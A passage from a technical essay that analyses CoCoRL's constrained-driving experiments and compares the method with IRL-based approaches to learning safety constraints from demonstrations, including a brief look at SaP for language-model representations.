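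Theorem 1 already rules out safety violations in these experiments, because linear programming solves the small problems exactly and the demonstrations satisfy the true constraints. A violation would have meant a bug. The returns are more informative, but IRL is a weak baseline here. A stronger one would be an idealised imitator that copies whichever demonstrated policy scores highest on the new goal. CoCoRL can't beat that imitator in the first two settings, because the rewards are linear in the features. It can improve on it only in the third, where a policy copied into a grid with random moves may break the limits.

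### The driving simulator

The driving experiments use highway-env, a two-dimensional simulator, and specifically its four-way intersection. The agent's car approaches the crossing among other cars and can speed up, slow down, turn left, turn right or go straight. By default, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation, an episode lasts 13 seconds and starts with ten vehicles, and the reward favours speed and arrival and deducts 5 for a collision. Lindner and colleagues replaced this reward with separate goals, preferences and costs based on nine features:

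| Feature | Role | True limit |
|---|---|---|
| reached the goal by turning left | goal | none |
| reached the goal by going straight | goal | none |
| reached the goal by turning right | goal | none |
| velocity | driver's preference | none |
| heading angle | driver's preference | none |
| exceeding the speed limit | cost | 0.2 |
| too close to another car | cost | 0.2 |
| collision | cost | 0.05 |
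| off the road | cost | 0.1 |

The limits are shares of time steps, so "safe" means speeding in at most 20% of steps, colliding in at most 5%, and so on. This is a lenient standard. If a trip has 13 steps and a crash takes up one of them, a car could crash on 65% of its trips and still respect the collision limit, ignoring discounting. The experiment tests whether an agent can recover limits from behaviour, so "safe" in its results does not mean roadworthy.

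The demonstrators are synthetic. Each one gets a goal and random preferences about velocity and heading, and an optimiser finds a good policy for it under the four true limits. A policy is a simple controller that chooses the route with the highest reward and sets the acceleration by a linear formula with five adjustable parameters. The other cars use the same family of controllers. So although the environment is continuous, the agent searches over only five numbers, within the same family of controllers that produced its demonstrations.

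The optimiser is a constrained cross-entropy method, which works by repeated guessing:

1. It draws a batch of candidate controllers from a bell-shaped distribution over the five parameters and runs each one in the simulator.
2. It ranks them by how many constraints they violate, then by the total size of the violations.
3. It keeps the top candidates. Once all of these satisfy every constraint, it ranks the feasible candidates by return instead and keeps the best.
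4. It fits a new distribution to the candidates it kept, and starts again.

For the demonstrators, the constraints in step 2 are the true ones. For CoCoRL, they are the faces of the hull.

Lindner and colleagues ran three tests, each with 5 random seeds and 30 different numbers of demonstrations. They mainly compared CoCoRL with Known Reward IRL, which should be the strongest of the IRL methods because it is given every driver's reward function.

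In the first test, the agent had the same kind of goal and traffic as the demonstrators. CoCoRL's policies stayed within the true limits, and with around 200 demonstrations they earned high returns. IRL earned decent returns but tended to be unsafe. It usually avoided crashes, which also lower the reward, but it ignored the limits that conflict with the reward, such as those on speed and distance to other cars.

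The second test is task transfer, in which all demonstrators turn left or right and the agent has to go straight. CoCoRL again produced safe policies that performed well. IRL broke the constraints substantially more often than before, probably because a penalty that suited the old rewards was the wrong size for the new one.

For environment transfer, the demonstrators drive among defensive cars that keep large distances, and the agent drives among aggressive cars that keep small distances. CoCoRL's policies were safe here too, but IRL's often weren't. In additional runs, Shared Reward IRL performed about as well as Known Reward IRL, Average IRL did much worse, and none of the three was safe.

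CoCoRL was also faster, taking about 5 hours per experiment compared with about 20 for IRL. It builds the hull first and then only needs to optimise a policy for the new goal, while IRL optimises policies repeatedly as it adjusts its penalty.

The result with 200 demonstrations doesn't test Theorem 3, although 200 is below the 810 in the earlier example. The drivers' rewards depend on destination, velocity and heading, but the hull in these experiments includes none of these, so an optimal driver need not be at one of its corners. In the task transfer, the new goal also doesn't come from the demonstrators' distribution. With five seeds and one simulated intersection, 200 is a rough indication of what this set-up needs.

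### The car that stands still

With few demonstrations the hull is small, and the optimiser sometimes failed to find any policy inside it. The optimiser finds its first feasible controller by guessing randomly, and random guesses are less likely to land in a small hull. In those cases Lindner and colleagues had the agent fall back on a default controller that stops the car before the intersection and keeps it there, which is safe and has a return of 0.

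So CoCoRL's safety record includes both policies from the hull and a fallback in which the car stands still. Lindner and colleagues checked the hull policies separately, and every one the optimiser found was truly safe. But the fallback relies on someone knowing beforehand that standing still is acceptable at this intersection, as it wouldn't be on a motorway.

If the designer does know this, they could give the learner the parked car as one more demonstration, because Theorem 1 applies to any safe policy, whoever supplies it. The hull would then include the parked car's policy and every mixture of it with the other drivers' policies, so a feasible policy would always exist. The optimiser would still have to find a good one, but it could start from the parked car instead of from a guess.

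### How much the four features gave away

The driving results depend most on the choice of features. The simulator has nine, but Lindner and colleagues built the convex hull on only the four that define the true constraints. They call this a simplification and say that CoCoRL also works with all nine if it has more demonstrations, and more diverse ones.

The task transfer works because the designer had already decided that direction has nothing to do with safety and left it out of the features. If the features had included one for going straight, it would have been zero throughout the convex hull of the demonstrations, and the agent could never have gone straight, however many more demonstrations of the same kind it was given.

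Liu and colleagues describe CoCoRL as assuming that any unseen behaviour is unsafe. That fits the gridworlds, where the features record everything the agent does. It's too strong for the intersection, where the agent may go straight even though no demonstrator does. Which behaviours count as unseen depends on the features, and here the designer chose them already knowing the correct constraints.

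After that choice, the learner was missing only two facts: that each of the four features has its own limit, and what those limits are. If it had known that each feature has its own limit, it wouldn't have needed a hull. It could have taken the highest value of each feature among the demonstrations as its limit, which is always safe (when the feature expectations are exact) and allows at least as much as the hull does. CoCoRL's advantage is that it also works when the true rules combine features in unknown ways, but the driving experiment has no such rule.

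The demonstrations were also safe by construction, because the optimiser that produced them knew the true limits. Human drivers come with no such assurance.

The results describe the final policy, not the controllers tried during training. The cross-entropy method runs batches of candidate controllers, including ones that speed, tailgate or crash, and discards candidates based on their violations. In a simulator this uses only computing time, but on a real road the agent would break the rules while searching for a policy that follows them.

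## Comparison with inverse reinforcement learning and other ways of learning constraints

Most methods for learning constraints infer them from what an expert avoided, so they usually assume a known reward. CoCoRL doesn't need to know the reward because it uses only what the demonstrators did.

### The usual loop

Later work follows the approach of *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019), which assumes that the expert's reward and the environment's dynamics are known. It also assumes that an allowed trajectory with total reward $R$ has a probability proportional to $e^R$, so the expert is more likely to choose trajectories with higher reward. A constraint rules out some trajectories and makes the remaining ones more likely. The method searches for the constraint that rules out the trajectories with the most total probability while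 still allowing every demonstration.

For example, a driver can take a direct road with a reward of 3, a ring road with a reward of 2 or a mountain road with a reward of 0. Without constraints, the ring road has a probability of 26%. If every demonstration uses the ring road, closing only the direct road raises this to 88%, while closing only the mountain road raises it to 27%. So the learner concludes that the direct road is forbidden. Closing both would raise the probability to 100%. In general, each further ban on something the expert didn't do makes the demonstrations more likely, so the algorithm needs a rule for when to stop.

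Scobee and Sastry's method needs a known reward. In an experiment with people walking around an obstacle, they first recorded people walking through the empty space and inferred the reward from those recordings. This works for a new obstacle, but not for traffic rules, because nobody has recordings of driving from before those rules existed.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to continuous environments with unknown dynamics. A neural network estimates whether each action in each state is permitted, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

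1. It trains a policy that collects as much of the known reward as it can within what the network permits.
2. It compares the policy's trajectories with the expert's.
3. It adjusts the network to permit more of what the expert does and less of what only the policy does.

An extra term in the objective favours permitting things, which keeps the network from forbidding more than it needs to.

This loop can forbid legal roads or fail to forbid illegal ones. If the drivers avoid the direct road only because they dislike its traffic lights, and the known reward leaves that out, the learner forbids a legal road. If the mountain road is illegal, the algorithm may stop before forbidding it, because hardly anyone would have taken it anyway. An agent whose new goal is in the mountains then breaks the law. CoCoRL with one feature per road would accept only the ring road, so it would exclude the illegal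 mountain road, but also the direct road even if it is legal.

### Several tasks with known rewards

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) addresses nearly the same problem as CoCoRL and was developed at the same time. Its experts also pursue different goals under a shared constraint, but the learner is given each expert's reward. The method alternates between training one constrained policy per task and choosing the cost function that best separates these policies from the experts. Using several tasks helps because one expert may avoid a place that another has a reason to visit.

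They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. With demonstrations of ten tasks, the learner approximately recovered the walls. With demonstrations of only one, it inferred walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs didn't work either. They report that the learner matched expert performance, but it was trained on demonstrations of all ten tasks, so this doesn't test how it performs on new goals.

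Kim and colleagues' guarantee for new tasks is also weaker than CoCoRL's on safety but stronger on reward. If the tasks come from a fixed distribution and the learner has seen enough of them, its policies are nearly as safe and as rewarding as the experts' *on average over tasks*. A policy could still violate the constraint badly on a rare task. CoCoRL's Theorem 1 guarantees safety on every task but does not bound the return. To identify the constraint exactly, Kim and colleagues need as many suitably different optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, which is 45 for a 3×3 grid with five actions.

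They call CoCoRL elegant but object that it makes the learner replay old behaviour, which may be extremely suboptimal on a new task. The objection holds in gridworlds with unchanged dynamics, where CoCoRL can't beat an imitator that copies the best demonstration. But in the conference version of their paper, Lindner and colleagues also tested such an imitator in the driving simulator, where it did much worse than CoCoRL when the task changed from turning to going straight.

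### Can a penalty replace a constraint?

A simpler approach would be to use ordinary IRL to infer a reward that already includes the rules. Lindner and colleagues argue against this with an example that has one state and two actions. Suppose a lorry driver can go through a village by High Street or Mill Lane, and the village lets each driver use each street for at most half of their trips. The only safe policy is to choose each street half the time.

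IRL assumes that the driver maximises a reward without constraints. Such a driver would mix the two streets only if both gave the same reward, so IRL has to infer equal rewards. But then always taking High Street, which breaks the rule, is also optimal. Proposition 1 generalises this example by showing that in some CMDPs, every reward that IRL could infer has unsafe optimal policies. The problem can also arise when the rule allows more than one safe policy. With a limit of 60%, a driver who prefers Mill Lane would use it 60% of the time, and IRL would still have to infer equal rewards.

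However, Proposition 1 shows only that *some* optimal policies are unsafe. A maximum entropy policy, which is as random as its objective allows, chooses between equally good streets with equal probability and is safe. More generally, if maximum entropy IRL matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, its policy has the same costs as the demonstrator's. So Proposition 1 can't by itself explain why maximum entropy IRL was unsafe in the CoCoRL experiments.

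A problem arises when the goal changes, because the learned reward contains no limit on the use of Mill Lane. If a new reward makes Mill Lane worth 1 more than High Street, a policy with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$ takes Mill Lane on 73% of trips.

Proposition 2 concerns drivers with different goals, and here randomness doesn't help. Suppose the learner knows that one driver values both streets at 1, while another values High Street at 0 and Mill Lane at 1. Both obey the rule by splitting their trips evenly. The learner needs a single penalty that explains both drivers' behavior when added to their rewards. The first driver's even split requires the same penalty on both streets, but the second's requires a penalty that is larger by 1 on Mill Lane, so no single penalty works. Assuming maximum entropy policies doesn't solve this, because such a policy splits trips evenly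 only when the streets are worth the same after the penalty.

Kim and colleagues point out that this doesn't apply to their method, because they scale the learned cost separately for each task. In the village, a cost of 1 on Mill Lane works if the learner multiplies it by 0 for the first driver and by 1 for the second. But the village has two rules, and Kim and colleagues learn only one cost function. The cost on Mill Lane would fail for a third driver who prefers High Street, because no non-negative multiple of it offsets that preference.

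Proposition 2 rules out a shared penalty *of fixed size*. The IRL baselines in the CoCoRL experiments use such a penalty, so they are easier to beat than a method that learns a cost and enforces it as a constraint.

### The case for IRL, and a reply

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) showed that the usual loop is often more complicated than necessary. In that loop, the agent maximises $r-\lambda c$, where $c$ is the learned cost and $\lambda$ is a multiplier that the constrained solver adjusts until the agent respects the limit. Since the learner already chooses $c$, it can learn the product $\lambda c$ directly and skip the search for $\lambda$, provided its class of cost functions includes every non-negative multiple of each member. With the reward known, the remaining problem is IRL.

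Hugessen and colleagues compared the simplified method, IRL, with an implementation of Anwar and colleagues' loop on five simulated robots. With a few changes to stabilise training, IRL collected significantly more reward before the first violation and had a significantly lower violation rate on three of four summary statistics. Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge that some of this improvement may come from a different policy optimiser.

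This doesn't contradict Proposition 2, because they learn from one task. For a new task, they recommend turning the learned function back into a constraint and finding a new multiplier for it.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine what happens without that last step. They compare learning an explicit cost with learning a "reward correction", a term that the agent adds to its reward. Ignoring other constants, their bound on the number of samples is larger for explicit costs by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at $\gamma=0.9$. Both are upper bounds, so this doesn't prove that explicit costs need more data.

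The correction is less reliable in a new environment. In the paper's example, a route through an unsafe state is worth 2 and a safe route is worth 1, but the expert takes the safe one. A correction of −1.5 at the unsafe state explains this, since it reduces the unsafe route's value to 0.5. Suppose that in the new environment the unsafe route is worth 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. After the correction, the unsafe route is worth 1, so the agent takes it, whereas an explicit ban on the unsafe state would still rule it out.

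The same thing happened in four gridworlds where Yue and colleagues changed the rewards and made the agent's moves more random. The reward corrections led to unsafe policies, while training with explicit costs led to safe ones. The safety guarantee holds only for hard constraints, and only for places that are off limits in both environments. With soft constraints, a learned cost no longer guarantees safety, although it is still more robust to changes in the reward than a reward correction is.

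I find these results easier to reconcile than their titles suggest.

Yue and colleagues transfer a penalty of fixed size, which Hugessen and colleagues advise against. IRL can be a good way to find a cost function, as long as the agent then treats that function as a constraint.

Neither result settles whether IRL could do CoCoRL's job, because the assumptions differ:

| Work | Demonstrators' rewards | Demonstrators | Constraints | Form of the cost |
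|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues | unknown | many, with different goals | several, on average cost | linear in given features |
| Kim and colleagues | known | many, with different goals | one, on average cost | any member of a chosen class |
| Hugessen and colleagues | known | one expert | one, on average cost | any member of a class closed under scaling |
| Yue and colleagues | known | one expert | hard, for the safety guarantee | any function of state and action |

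The known reward matters most, because without it the learner can't separate rules from tastes.

### Constraints that depend on the brakes

Even with known rewards, a learned constraint may not be the rule the expert had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider an expert who must never hit a tree. A safe expert also never drives towards the tree so fast that braking can't prevent a crash. The demonstrations contain neither crashes nor states where a crash is unavoidable, so the learner forbids both. Control theorists call the set of states from which failure is inevitable, including failure itself, a backward reachable tube.

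The tube depends on the vehicle, since a car with better brakes can recover from more situations. Qadri and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the usual loop recovers exactly this tube, provided the expert is random enough to visit every state outside it. They also ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm on about 200 simulated navigation tasks around a circular obstacle. The learned constraint nearly matched the obstacle for an agile vehicle and was noticeably larger for a sluggish one.

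A constraint learned from a sluggish vehicle makes an agile one too cautious. Transferring a constraint from an agile vehicle to a sluggish one is less of a problem if the learner has recovered only the obstacle, because the sluggish vehicle can then calculate how early it needs to brake.

Qadri and colleagues describe CoCoRL but don't test it. Whether their argument applies to it depends on the features. If one feature records collisions, the hull limits collisions and contains nothing about braking distances. But if every combination of position and speed has its own feature, the features for approaches too fast to stop in time are zero throughout the hull. A car with better brakes is then also barred from those approaches, even though it could stop in time. This makes CoCoRL more conservative but not unsafe.

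Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics and whose values in the demonstrations a new vehicle can match. CoCoRL needs much the same kind of features for its constraints to be useful in a new environment.

### Dropping CoCoRL's assumptions

Later methods drop some of CoCoRL's restrictions but lose its safety guarantee. MOCI, introduced by Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, also learns from experts with unknown preferences, and tries to recover those preferences along with the constraints. It estimates which group each trajectory belongs to, fits a reward to each group, and forbids an unvisited cell if doing so makes the demonstrations sufficiently more likely. It repeats these steps with the updated rewards and constraints.

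In a 6×6 grid, ten trajectories came from an expert who likes grass and ten from one who likes rocks. Neither expert may enter water. MOCI correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some dry cells that neither expert had visited. Over 50 runs, it found on average 95.5% of the forbidden cells, and 87% of the cells it marked were really forbidden.

With one feature per cell, CoCoRL would forbid every unvisited cell, so it would be more restrictive than MOCI but would always forbid the water. MOCI also needs to know the number of groups in advance and handles only hard constraints, whereas CoCoRL needs no groups and allows limits on average cost.

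Grouping the trajectories seems to contribute little. When Shah and colleagues put them all into one group, MOCI still found 93.5% of the forbidden cells, and the difference from using several groups was much smaller than the variation between runs. On a 5×5 grid, MOCI had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods designed for a single kind of expert. But the one-group version also had an error of about 0.027 in the 50-run test, so most of the improvement probably doesn't come from grouping.

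CF-KKT, a method from October 2026, learns constraints as neural networks from safe data. This relaxes CoCoRL's assumption about the form of the constraints, but CF-KKT mostly relies on known rewards, which CoCoRL was designed not to require.

In 2025, CoCoRL researchers Xin Chen and Andreas Krause worked with Yarden As to apply the geometric idea to language models. Their method, SaP, learns a polytope in the space of a model's internal representations. It finds the polytope's faces by training a classifier on examples labelled safe or unsafe, rather than by running Quickhull, so unlike CoCoRL it needs unsafe examples as well as safe ones.

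CoCoRL's safety proof relies on feature expectations being averages over trips, so it doesn't apply to SaP. A language model's representation of a text isn't such an average, and nothing guarantees that a point halfway between the representations of two harmless texts represents something harmless. The faces of SaP's polytope are only as reliable as the classifier and its labels.
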